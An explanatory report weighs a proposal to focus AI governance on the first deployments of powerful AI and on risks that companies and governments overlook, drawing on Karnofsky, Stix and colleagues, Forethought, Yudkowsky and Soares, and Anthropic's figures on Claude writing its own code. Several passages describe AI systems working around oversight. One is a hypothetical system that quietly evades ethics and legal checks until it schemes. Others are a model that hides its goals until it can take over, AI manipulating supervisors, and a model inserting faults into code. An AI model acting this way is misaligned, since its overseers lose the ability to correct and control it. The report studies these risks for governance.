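# The first deployments of powerful AI, and what important actors overlook, as places to focus AI governance

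## What leverage, crunch periods and blind spots mean here

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, institutions and company decisions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it happens in small organisations, such as think tanks, university centres and charities with a handful of researchers. Suppose one of these groups has money for one more year of work. It could draft reporting rules for a legislature, train newcomers to the field, or prepare advice for the week in which a company decides whether to deploy its most capable model yet, but it can't do all three well. Which would do the most good depends on leverage, meaning how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome if the group spends it in one place or period instead of another.

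One proposal is to focus AI governance on the short periods around the first few deployments of very powerful AI systems, and on the important risks and useful actions that companies and governments fail to notice. It comes from *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. The post, labelled "exploratory, brainstormy", covers ten ways of thinking about AI strategy and describes this proposal in two sentences. In one, Stein-Perlman writes that work on the blind spots of important actors, and on some key decisions or "crunchy" periods, "seems high-leverage". The other is about AI in particular, and there Stein-Perlman is more tentative, using "might be" for the first few deployments of powerful systems.

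The proposal is only those two sentences, and Stein-Perlman gives no argument for them, having remarked a little earlier that the field lacks a good account of leverage. A comment under the LessWrong forum's copy of *Framing AI strategy*, which the author last updated in May 2023, adds two further readings on leverage but no defence of the proposal. Anyone weighing the proposal therefore has to assemble the case for it from other people's work, and it would be unfair to attribute that case to Stein-Perlman.

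### Choosing between futures and choosing within one

The two sentences come at the end of a longer discussion of a different choice, what sort of future to prepare for. A "world", in Stein-Perlman's usage, is a possible future that meets some condition, such as human-level AI appearing around 2030. Ideally, a group would multiply how likely each future is by how much the group's work would improve it, and favour the futures that score highest. On this view, human-level AI in 2050 deserves more work than human-level AI in the year 3000, because people today can foresee it better and affect it more, and because fewer others will have worked on it by the time it matters.

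Choosing within a future means deciding where to focus once a group has settled, or at least assumed, which future to prepare for. A group that assumes human-level AI will arrive around 2030 still has to decide which people, decisions and months to focus on. Similarly, a farmer who expects a dry summer still has to decide which field to water first. The proposal to focus on first deployments and blind spots is entirely about choosing within a future. Evidence about which future to prepare for may not help with that choice, or the reverse. For instance, good reasons to expect powerful AI soon do not show that a launch week matters more than the legislative session before it.

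In a footnote, Stein-Perlman offers a rule of thumb for choosing between futures. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that there are only two outcomes, success and failure. If *p* is the chance of success in some future, the odds of success are *p*/(1−*p*), so an even chance gives odds of 1 to 1 and a one-in-five chance gives odds of 1 to 4. The second assumption is that each extra unit of preparation multiplies these odds by the same factor, and so raises their logarithm by the same amount. The chance of success plotted against preparation is then a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top.

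The rule comes from the slope of that curve. If *x* = ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) is the log-odds, then d*x*/d*p* = 1/*p* + 1/(1−*p*) = 1/(*p*(1−*p*)), so d*p*/d*x* = *p*(1−*p*). The factor *p* appears because improving tiny odds by a tenth adds very little probability, and the factor 1−*p* appears because a nearly safe future has little risk of failure left to remove. The slope is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals one quarter. Multiplying by 4 scales that peak to 1, so 4*p*(1−*p*) is how much the same effort changes a future's *p* compared with that of a future at even odds.

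| Chance of success now | 4*p*(1−*p*) | Chance after improving the odds by a tenth | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 21.6% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 1% | about 0.04 | 1.1% | 0.1 |

The rule is symmetrical, so a future with a 90% chance of success also gets 0.36. The rule can also reverse a ranking based on likelihood alone. In an invented example, a future with a 30% chance of coming about and a 10% chance of going well scores 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.11. Another future, with a 15% chance of coming about and a 50% chance of going well, scores 0.15 × 1, or 0.15, so it gets more of the group's attention despite being less likely.

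Stein-Perlman warns that the rule works only for a future that sits on a single logistic curve, which a mix of unlike futures does not. If one future is 99% sure to go well, another is 99% sure to go badly, and the two are equally likely, the average chance of success is 50%. The formula gives that average a score of 1, the highest possible. But each future on its own scores about 0.04, and work on the pair is as futile as work on either. "Human-level AI in 2030" may well be such a mix, since it includes worlds with careful companies and worlds with reckless ones.

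The formula also doesn't account for the fact that work aimed at 2030 would help nearly as much if the date turned out to be 2031. Stein-Perlman has a weak hunch that the true curve has heavier tails than the logistic, which would generally make futures with a very high or very low chance of success score even lower. On a Cauchy curve, a standard heavy-tailed case, a future with a 10% chance of success would score about 0.1 instead of 0.36. The rule also requires a value for *p*, and Stein-Perlman admits to being confused about it.

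The formula leaves out how good the future would be if the disaster did not happen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, adds this term and compares cases in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. In two rough estimates, a future without an AI takeover is some 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Likelihood aside, anyone working to prevent a takeover should therefore favour the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by that much more there. Forethought finds this plausible for researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once, but less so for funders, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. The numbers are guesses, and Forethought says the same exercise on another day might have favoured the 2027 case. The conclusion that the answer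 depends on who is acting seems more robust. Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of this point in 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He argued that if transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) comes soon, people worried about safety already know roughly which projects will build it, and some of them work there.

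None of this determines when to act within a given future, or which actors to focus on. The 4*p*(1−*p*) rule treats preparation as a single total that grows steadily with work, so an hour of effort adds the same amount regardless of its timing or the actor involved. The proposal to focus on first deployments and blind spots implies that an hour adds more in some months, and with some actors, than in others. The two ideas are broadly compatible, but arguments or evidence for the rule don't support the proposal.

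### The stages of deployment

To an outsider "the first few deployments" probably sounds like launch days. Specialists use the word more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deployment as making an AI system available for its intended use, and it counts use by the developer itself (internal deployment) as well as use by private customers or the public (external deployment). It helps to split the external half again, which gives three stages:

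- **Internal deployment** is use of a system by its own developer, often before anyone outside has access.
- **Limited release** is access for selected outside users only.
- **General release** is access for anyone who signs up or pays.

A restaurant does much the same with a new dish. The cooks eat it at the staff meal, then some invited guests try it on a quiet evening, and then it goes on the menu.

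Companies can use an AI system internally long before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before the public release, and that some systems may never leave the company. Even frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, use the word "deployment" inconsistently. Anthropic wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted by Pistillo, that staff had used versions of it "substantially internally before deploying it", where "deploying" can only mean release to outsiders.

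Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to "exclusively" because it would exclude a model that a company sells to customers while also using it to write training code or test its next system. They instead count any model that the developer uses for work that materially shapes its own AI research, development or infrastructure. They seem right to reject "exclusively", since the risks of in-house use continue after a model is released.

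The stage of deployment matters a great deal for the small group with a year to spend, but Stein-Perlman does not specify which stage the "first few deployments" belong to. If the important decisions are about general release, the group can watch for announcements and prepare to comment. If they are about internal use, the company may make them without anyone outside knowing. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards, sometimes as "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that a developer may let them change code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and independent researchers notice problems in public products, but they don't see these internal systems.

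The law does not settle what "deployment" means either. Stix and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that several legal frameworks define "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use of its system. Some mention "own use" explicitly, while others refer to using a system without specifying where. It is unclear whether regulators would read these definitions to cover internal use.

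### Crunch periods

A crunch period is a short time in which a few decisions shape much of what follows. The most important ones come just before and after a critical deployment. A house buyer, for example, may save for ten years and live in the house for thirty, but in the two weeks between the survey and signing the contract, they settle the price, the loan and who pays to fix the damp in the cellar.

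*What's going on with crunch time*, a forum post, gives the most careful treatment of the idea. It describes the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out as points on a timeline, some more important than others and some easier to influence. Crunch time is a period when important decisions cluster together. By this definition, it may not happen. The decisions might form several clusters, the most important ones might already have been made, or the cluster might come at different times for people in government and people in AI companies. A crunch could last a day or five years, and it could depend on one decision by one actor or on thousands.

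However important a crunch period is, it is high-leverage only for people who can affect what happens in it. A company's decision to deploy a new system may be very important, for example, but a group that knows nobody at the company may have no way to influence it.

Writers also use "crunch" for different periods, so two people who agree that the crunch is what matters could mean quite different months. *Slowing AI crunch time* puts it "shortly before critical models are deployed" and says time in that period is broadly more valuable than time before it, though "the exact difference is unclear". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used the term in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin for the period between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. Cotra thinks this period could last a year or less,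 and it might not include any public launches.

### Blind spots

A blind spot is an important risk or a useful action that an actor does not notice by default. For example, a household might check the locks every night but never think to test the smoke alarm, and so not notice that the battery is dead. The dead battery is the overlooked risk, and testing the alarm is the overlooked action. A landlord who knows about the battery but refuses to pay for a new one does not have a blind spot, because the landlord has a reason, good or bad, that a reminder will not change.

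Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers have inherited assumptions from product regulation that "create blind spots" when applied to AI. Two of these assumptions are that danger comes from use by outsiders and that legal duties begin when a product reaches the market. Their starkest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law. As they read it, enforcement would apply only once a company released a system externally, however dangerous its in-house use might be. It is hard to tell from a bill's text whether such a gap is a blind spot or a deliberate concession to industry, and the same doubt applies to many supposed oversights.

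Oversights about possible actions may be the more common kind. Katja Grace, commenting on a draft of Stein-Perlman's post, guessed that people notice only a few of the things they could do, mostly those they have seen others do. Stein-Perlman uses "affordance" to mean an action that an actor might take if someone pointed it out.

### Four views of where the year should go

People who want to prioritize the first deployments hold that a few decisions around them will matter so much, and will be open enough to influence, that a governance group should plan its year around being useful then. Advocates of early preparation reply that laws, trained people and trust take years to build, so a group that waits for the crunch period will have nothing to offer. Others doubt that any handful of deployments is decisive, because they expect AI to change the world gradually, through many systems and users,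 with plenty of chances to correct mistakes. The case for focusing on blind spots is that a company or government may be glad to take a helpful step it simply hasn't thought of. Pointing out that step takes little effort and may achieve more than a long campaign against the actor's interests.

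## The case for concentrating on the first deployments

Stein-Perlman gave no argument for the proposal, but other people's work suggests four reasons why the first deployments of very powerful AI might deserve special attention. Few people make the decisions, the first systems help to build the next ones, some mistakes are permanent, and later rules tend to follow the pattern of the first. The grouping is this report's reconstruction, and each reason has its own premises, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

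### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, has given an unusually detailed account of what a company might face at a first deployment. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) considers a company that may be about to build extremely powerful AI and can't tell whether it will be safe. The company may cause a global catastrophe if it hurries, but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause one instead. He calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners. A careful runner has to stay ahead of the reckless ones without going so fast that they step on a mine themselves.

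In a longer treatment of the problem, Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. Its lead time, the period before others can match its system, is more than six months but less than two years. He also imagines a regulator, IAIA (International AI Agency, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), which tracks AI projects around the world and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private charity to an agency backed by a treaty, and its power comes mainly from governments' respect for its advice. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA mean well and trust each other, which he admits is rosy.

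At the start, Magma doesn't trust its own system because it may be misaligned, meaning that training may have given it goals its developers did not intend. A capable system might hide such goals until nobody could stop it. Magma therefore puts most of its effort into making the system safe and testing whether it is. It also tightens security to contain the system and to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are nearly all anyone needs to run a copy. It seeks deals with rivals, including a possible merger, so that neither side has to rush. It shares information that would help others be careful, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors, but withholds information that would help a careless developer catch up.

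IAIA spends this period trying to get other developers to behave like Magma. It monitors their projects, passes on safety methods, and offers endorsements that help careful companies recruit. If a company won't cooperate, IAIA pushes for penalties or even closure.

Suppose Magma then becomes confident that one of its systems is powerful and safe. Other developers may still deploy dangerous systems, so Karnofsky's advice changes from holding back to deploying with some urgency. Magma can use the system to help make its successors safe, find and patch security holes, and look for signs of rogue AI. It can also sell products that take money dangerous systems would otherwise make. IAIA can raise the standard for everyone else, for instance by requiring any system above a certain capability to do as well in safety tests as one trained with Magma's best methods. Magma also has to keep improving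 its systems, because these measures work much less well if a careless rival overtakes it.

Karnofsky sees several ways this could fail. Safety methods that worked on one system may stop working on a stronger one, and careless developers may put in more resources than careful ones. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even if most systems are safe. IAIA might then urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including credible threats of force. If things go well, the risk from misaligned AI eventually becomes very low, and the main remaining worry is what people do with AI that obeys them.

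Commercial pressure leads a company to make its systems safe enough to sell, but Karnofsky thinks that making them safe against catastrophe could take much more work, and work of a different kind. The market also doesn't reward a company for merging with a rival to avoid a race, or for security that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The actions of a company in Magma's position could therefore depend heavily on how well its leaders understand the risk, and an outside group might be able to improve that understanding. The group needn't wait until Magma exists. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that companies should already be practising how to keep dangerous research private, and that people should be working out how something like IAIA would monitor AI projects.

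### Few people decide

Magma would probably have only a few leaders, so a group with good advice would have few people to persuade. This is the appeal of focusing on a decision that a few people make. The argument holds only if those people actually control the decision, are open to advice, and are within reach of outsiders before they decide.

The premise that a handful of people are in charge is plausible, at least for internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research describe three groups to which a company might give access to a new in-house system: all its staff, selected teams, or a few people such as the chief executive and the board. Restricting access reduces the risk of careless use but leaves fewer people who know enough to object. By the time of a general release, however, customers, journalists and regulators can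 all apply pressure.

It's less clear how free these people are to refuse a deployment. Karnofsky points out that shareholders could sue an ordinary company for refusing to deploy a profitable system that carries a risk of global catastrophe, and that many of the final decision-makers may be thinking mainly of their duty to shareholders. He would like companies to set up boards and governance structures that can make such a decision well. That legal work is too slow to do in the week before a deployment.

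Reaching the decision-makers is probably the hardest part, since outsiders may not know there is a decision to make. Having few decision-makers therefore gives employees, board members and a few trusted advisers more influence, but it may give a think tank less.

### The first systems help to build the next ones

An AI company has good reasons to use its best system internally before selling it. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, and a system that can do some of their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Selling the system would also let competitors use it. Stix and colleagues expect these incentives to grow as AI improves. One company they cite, Safe Superintelligence, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that outsiders may never get to use the systems it builds before then.

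If these systems do much of the work on their successors, an early deployment has effects long after the system itself is out of date. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives a rough calculation of how much this could speed up progress. It assumes that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about threefold a year, so that after a year a developer needs a third as much computing power for the same performance. If an internal system raised this rate to ninefold a year, efficiency would triple in six months instead of a year, because 9<sup>1/2</sup> = 3.

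Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but going from a threefold to a ninefold yearly gain only doubles the speed. If the speed tripled, the yearly gain would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold, and a year's progress would take four months. In either case, the company could then replace the system with a better one and speed up again.

Their April 2025 calculation was hypothetical. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the frontier developer Anthropic, gives figures on how much work its model Claude was doing inside the company.

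| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Engineers direct and review the work |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, so it overstates the gain in productivity |
| Speed-up when Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
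| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 model | 64%, April 2026 model | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

By comparison, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code run 4 times as fast. The caveat about next steps matters more. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore help a researcher who had gone off course, but it was not yet better than the researcher overall.

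Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the question and the scoring. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

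These figures strongly support the premise that AI systems are doing much of the work on their successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that each new Claude could come from the version before it, with no human involvement. The argument also depends on faults passing from one system to the next without anyone catching them, and the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, as one would expect if checking were falling behind. But it also uses Claude to review code, and estimates that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

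Anthropic's figures also make it harder to identify the first deployment that mattered. Claude's share of the code rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months, across several models, so anyone who wanted to focus on the point when AI began to build AI would have had trouble deciding when that was.

### Some mistakes cannot be undone

The first deployments of powerful AI matter more if some mistakes can't be corrected later. Otherwise, they are mostly a chance to learn. For example, if someone steals the weights of a very powerful system, neither the developer nor a later rule can take back the copy, and the thieves may be much less careful with it than the developer.

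*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two larger disasters that could begin with internal deployment. In one, a company gives a system the broad task of improving its AI research. The system cuts training costs by two-thirds, so its developers trust it with more. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. It gets more done each time it quietly works around one of these obstacles, and training rewards it for that, so getting round people becomes a habit and then a goal. Stix and colleagues call it scheming when a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners, and the developers might be unable to take back control.

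The other disaster could happen even if the AI is aligned. In this scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a system that is better than any human expert at persuasion, planning and hacking. They begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps innocently at first, and eventually use it against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but this one would need only a few. Outsiders might get no warning, because better software can make a system far more capable without new data centres for them to notice.

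Both stories are hypothetical, and each needs several things to go wrong in a row. Stix and colleagues still think companies should have defences in place before anyone in the company uses such a system. They recommend first testing it for scheming, and narrowing access as systems become more capable. A technical team would monitor use, and an oversight board would decide who may use the system and for what. The company would tell selected government agencies what the system can do and draw up emergency plans with them. In return, governments might offer help with security, energy or permits. Stix and colleagues also suggest limiting the share of critical code that an internal system may write on its own. About a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, though engineers reviewed it, so a group that wanted such a limit would have needed to press for it early.

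Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that nobody gets a second try with the most dangerous systems. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of its online supplement, divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, After, some AI system, or group of systems, could do so if it preferred to. Safety methods have to work After, though researchers can safely test them only Before. This is true even if AI improves gradually, because some system will still be the first that could really take over.

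Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving an AI the chance to take over with making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could try Bob out as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour would be poor evidence of what he'd do with a real army. Researchers could instead trick a weak AI into believing that it could take over, and watch what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to fall for fake weapons is not the same as one that has found real ones. They object in a similar way to having several superintelligences police each other, since that plan would also have to work the first time. As an example of a good theory failing outside the conditions in which people tested it, they give Newton's physics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but breaks down near the speed of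 light.

The online essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is more hopeful about testing. It argues that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones, so researchers can develop and test safety methods on the models they have. Someone who takes this view might also object that Bob's career is unrealistic, because he would really start as an intern, become a manager, and perhaps serve as mayor of a real town before anyone offered him control of the country. To fool everyone, he would have to hide his intentions perfectly at every step while still making ordinary mistakes in the rest of his work. The likely reply is that Bob's supervisors would correct the faults they could see, but would have no way to check for the others until he controlled the army.

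This depends on how much a system's behaviour changes once it has a real chance of winning, and there is no direct evidence about that yet. A review of the book in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to make AI safe, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The third matters most here, because if there are many smaller failures in the years before that system and people learn from them, they will face the first dangerous deployment with less uncertainty.

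Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their argument only partly supports the proposal. It implies that one deployment is overwhelmingly important, but they conclude that no government should allow anyone to attempt it. A group that agreed with them would therefore work to prevent that deployment, and would need to succeed well before it was due to happen.

### The first rules become the pattern for later ones

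Karnofsky sketches how rules for AI might spread. Researchers develop tests for whether a system is dangerous, and the leading companies promise not to build or deploy one that fails. New companies feel some pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments later write similar principles into regulations and treaties. If rules spread this way, a standard that two or three companies adopt around an early deployment could become international law, along with any mistakes in it.

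This gives the first deployments special leverage only if later rule-makers copy earlier ones and old rules are hard to change. Leicht gives some support for the second condition in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expecting that much of this decade's legislation will still apply to the most advanced AI systems, sometimes with paradoxical results. Older technologies and the government interventions of 2026 both provide some evidence of how long early choices last.

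Leicht also expects the important choices to come between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence, a gap that he thinks will probably last some years. During that time, he expects AI to be a major political issue and governments to be open to drastic measures, both sensible and disastrous. He compares this to building a dam, where the builders can only watch once they have poured the concrete and diverted the river. At the Vajont dam in Italy in the 1960s, engineers under pressure to carry on ignored early warnings, and the disaster that followed killed thousands.

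This is an unusually long crunch period, and it begins after a deployment has spread through the economy. Leicht would rather soften the effects of AI on jobs, widen other countries' access to it, and help officials understand it, so that politics is calmer when the big decisions have to be made. He doesn't recommend drafting rules for superintelligence now, because too little is known about it and no legislature would take them up. A group that agreed would prepare for the crunch period by working on these more ordinary-looking problems.

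### What changes as a critical deployment approaches

Even if important decisions are made around the first deployments, it doesn't follow that effort then achieves more than effort at other times. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman lists changes that are likely by then, several of which should make each hour of work achieve more. More capable models will help with safety research, and people will know better what the critical systems look like and so which safety problems to work on. Companies will be able to pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, which they can't do before the system exists. Governments and companies will be more aware of the risks and keener to act, and there may be new opportunities.

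Some of the changes on the list are unhelpful to a small group. Far more people will be trying to influence AI, so each of them may have less influence. The world may also be changing so fast that plans go out of date in weeks. And many of the changes depend on whether people realise that a critical deployment is near, because a government won't act urgently if it thinks it has five more years.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) also argues that people today may have more leverage over early transformations (large changes that AI brings to the world) than over later ones. They can predict the early ones better, and nobody else can work on the first. Later transformations will have other people to work on them, and probably more people, since attention to AI is likely to grow. Eventually AI systems may do so much of this work themselves that what a small group wrote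 years before makes little difference.

Forethought adds that the earliest changes aren't always the best ones to work on, because small changes tend to come before big ones and some later problems need an early start. If anything, its argument favours the year before a launch, when fewer people are paying attention, over the launch week itself. It therefore supports focusing on the first deployments more strongly than it supports focusing on a short crunch.

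### Which deployments count as first

AI might change the world a great deal before any system can do almost everything a person can, which is what people usually picture when they hear "very powerful AI". If so, a group that waited for human-level AI would miss the deployments it most wanted to influence. Forethought illustrates this with three paths that AI might take.

| Path | What happens before human-level AI or superintelligence | What Forethought would emphasise |
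|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very fast | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up business and research, fortunes grow, and many people lose their jobs | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and a healthy balance of power among people |
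| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans that rely on better coordination |

The usual picture of a first deployment is that one company has powerful AI while the world looks much as it does now and the same institutions are in charge. This fits the silent path best. On the turbocharged path, different people may be in government, and AI may be a much bigger political issue. On the epistemics path, leaders may have far better advice than is available today, or AI assistants may have misled them for years. Detailed advice for today's decision-makers could be useless on either of these last two paths.

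Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to imagine. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of human level should already be able to change a lot. This fits what happened in 2026, when an Anthropic project to find security flaws used a single model to uncover more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the project's first weeks. AI was already affecting the world while the model's developer still relied on people to set the direction of its research. A fast intelligence explosion could still follow, but AI would already have had substantial effects before it began.

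The objection is good, but it changes the proposal's target more than it defeats the proposal. A group could accept it and focus on the first wide use of AI agents in the economy, or of AI advisers in government. It might even try to influence the order in which changes arrive. If the silent path looks both likely and avoidable, Forethought suggests speeding up the changes that would help people handle later ones, such as tools for coordination. But the group can't assume that "the first few deployments" refers to the same events on every path.

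### Whether one careful company restrains the others

Suppose Magma's leaders take good advice, test the system properly and hold it back for six months. A rival might still deploy a similar system, and the effort that went into Magma's decision would then have achieved very little.

Karnofsky answers that a careful company can reduce the danger even if others don't imitate it. He hopes that at any time the careful developers together will be strong enough to contain the careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. Magma would use its lead to make its own system safe, then use that system to strengthen the world's defences, while IAIA dealt with the companies that would not follow.

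This answer depends on the careful company having a lead. Magma leads by at least six months in Karnofsky's scenario, and if real rivals trail by less than that, a careful company has little time to act. *Slowing AI* points out that a leading developer that slows down now can't use the same lead to slow down later. Some policies would also shrink the lead. A temporary ban on very large training runs, for example, would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Raising the cost of computing power would instead slow everyone roughly equally, and restricting the spread of ideas would slow the followers more.

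It also depends on safe systems being good at defence, which the security project partly tested. The model was very good at finding flaws, but Anthropic says patching became the bottleneck because people could not keep up. Magma's defensive work would presumably run into the same problem, since finding flaws makes the world safer only if someone fixes them before attackers find them.

The weakest part of the answer is IAIA. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that one company could pause at once, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change which company was in front. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to take part, each able to check on the others, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Fudan University's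 *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the timing, since the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Whatever its motives, Anthropic seems right that a pause by one company would not bind the rest.

The deals Karnofsky recommended in 2022 appeal most to companies that would each like to slow down but are afraid to do it alone. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, strongly rejected the idea that all developers are in this position. If some developers want to go fast, an agreement that only removes the fear of falling behind won't be enough, and IAIA would need real power over companies that don't want to join.

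Some evidence suggests that caution can spread anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, after a wave of incidents with rogue AI, two leading companies seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety. They were also careful not to slow down so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary.

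So a careful company may have some influence on its rivals, up to the point where caution would lose them customers. Beyond that point, Karnofsky's answer needs outside enforcement, and a group that wants to help with enforcement has to start before the first deployment. Anthropic cites the treaty that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles as its example of successful verification, and notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

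## The case for working on what important actors overlook

The other half of the proposal is to look for risks that a company or government has failed to notice, and for useful steps that a company hasn't taken only because nobody there has thought of them. These steps would meet no resistance, so a company might gladly take one as soon as someone suggested it. A binding deal among rival developers, by contrast, takes years to arrange because some of them have reasons to resist it.

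The part of Stein-Perlman's post on affordances contains most of an argument for this. The definition there, which Stein-Perlman credits to Alex Gray, calls affordances "partial" actions, presumably because an outsider supplies the outline and the actor works out the rest. Stein-Perlman thinks there are probably excellent actions that actors would be happy to take but wouldn't come up with by themselves. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

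1. Some action would make AI go better.
2. The action would also suit the actor, or at least cost it little.
3. The actor hasn't thought of it and won't do so soon.
4. An outsider can find it and get the right person to listen.

If all four hold, the outsider spends a few weeks thinking and has a conversation or two, while the actor supplies the staff, money and authority. The outsider doesn't have to overcome any opposition. How much this achieves depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the actor would have had the same idea six months later, the outsider has gained six months, which could matter enormously just before a critical deployment but hardly at all when none is near.

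The second and third steps are in some tension. If an action is cheap and good for the company, its own staff have strong reason to find it, so an outsider who thinks they have missed it should wonder what the staff know that the outsider doesn't. In her comment on Stein-Perlman's draft, Katja Grace guesses that people mostly notice actions they have seen others take, which may explain how staff could miss one. Most people never consider telling someone to shut up, for example, but they might start doing it after seeing someone do it very smoothly. Her example from technology is the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists met to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. It gave people in other fields the idea of doing "something like the Asilomar Conference".

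If Grace is right, good options can go unused for years because nobody has gone first, and persuading one company to take an unfamiliar step could also lead other companies to see it as something they could do. But her comment is a guess from everyday life, though she says she expects it to apply to AI strategy too.

### Not knowing, nobody's job, and not wanting to

Suppose an AI company records everything its in-house models do and deletes the records after thirty days. In the tenth week, engineers discover that one model has been inserting faults into the company's code from the start, and they can't tell which of its early changes to recheck. An outsider who learns about the thirty-day limit knows that the company has a problem, but doesn't know why it has one.

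Perhaps nobody thought about the thirty-day setting, and somebody just copied the default from the company's web servers. In that case, an email might be enough to get it changed.

Perhaps the safety team knows that the records disappear and would like to keep them, but the infrastructure team pays for storage, and each team assumes the other is dealing with the problem. Everyone who reads the outsider's email will agree with it, but the records will keep disappearing until someone with authority over both teams makes one of them responsible for keeping the records. An outsider can still help by proposing which team that should be.

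Or perhaps the company's lawyers asked for the deletion because someone suing the company could use the records as evidence. In that case, the company learns nothing new from the email. The outsider would need a legal requirement, a large customer who insists on the records, or some other way to change what the company wants. Work on blind spots was supposed to avoid these slow and expensive kinds of influence.

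The argument works fully only if the company doesn't know about the problem. The third step fails if fixing the problem is nobody's job, and the second fails if the company prefers not to act. Unfortunately, these three cases look the same from outside. The gap that Kwon and Casper found in a proposed US law is an example.

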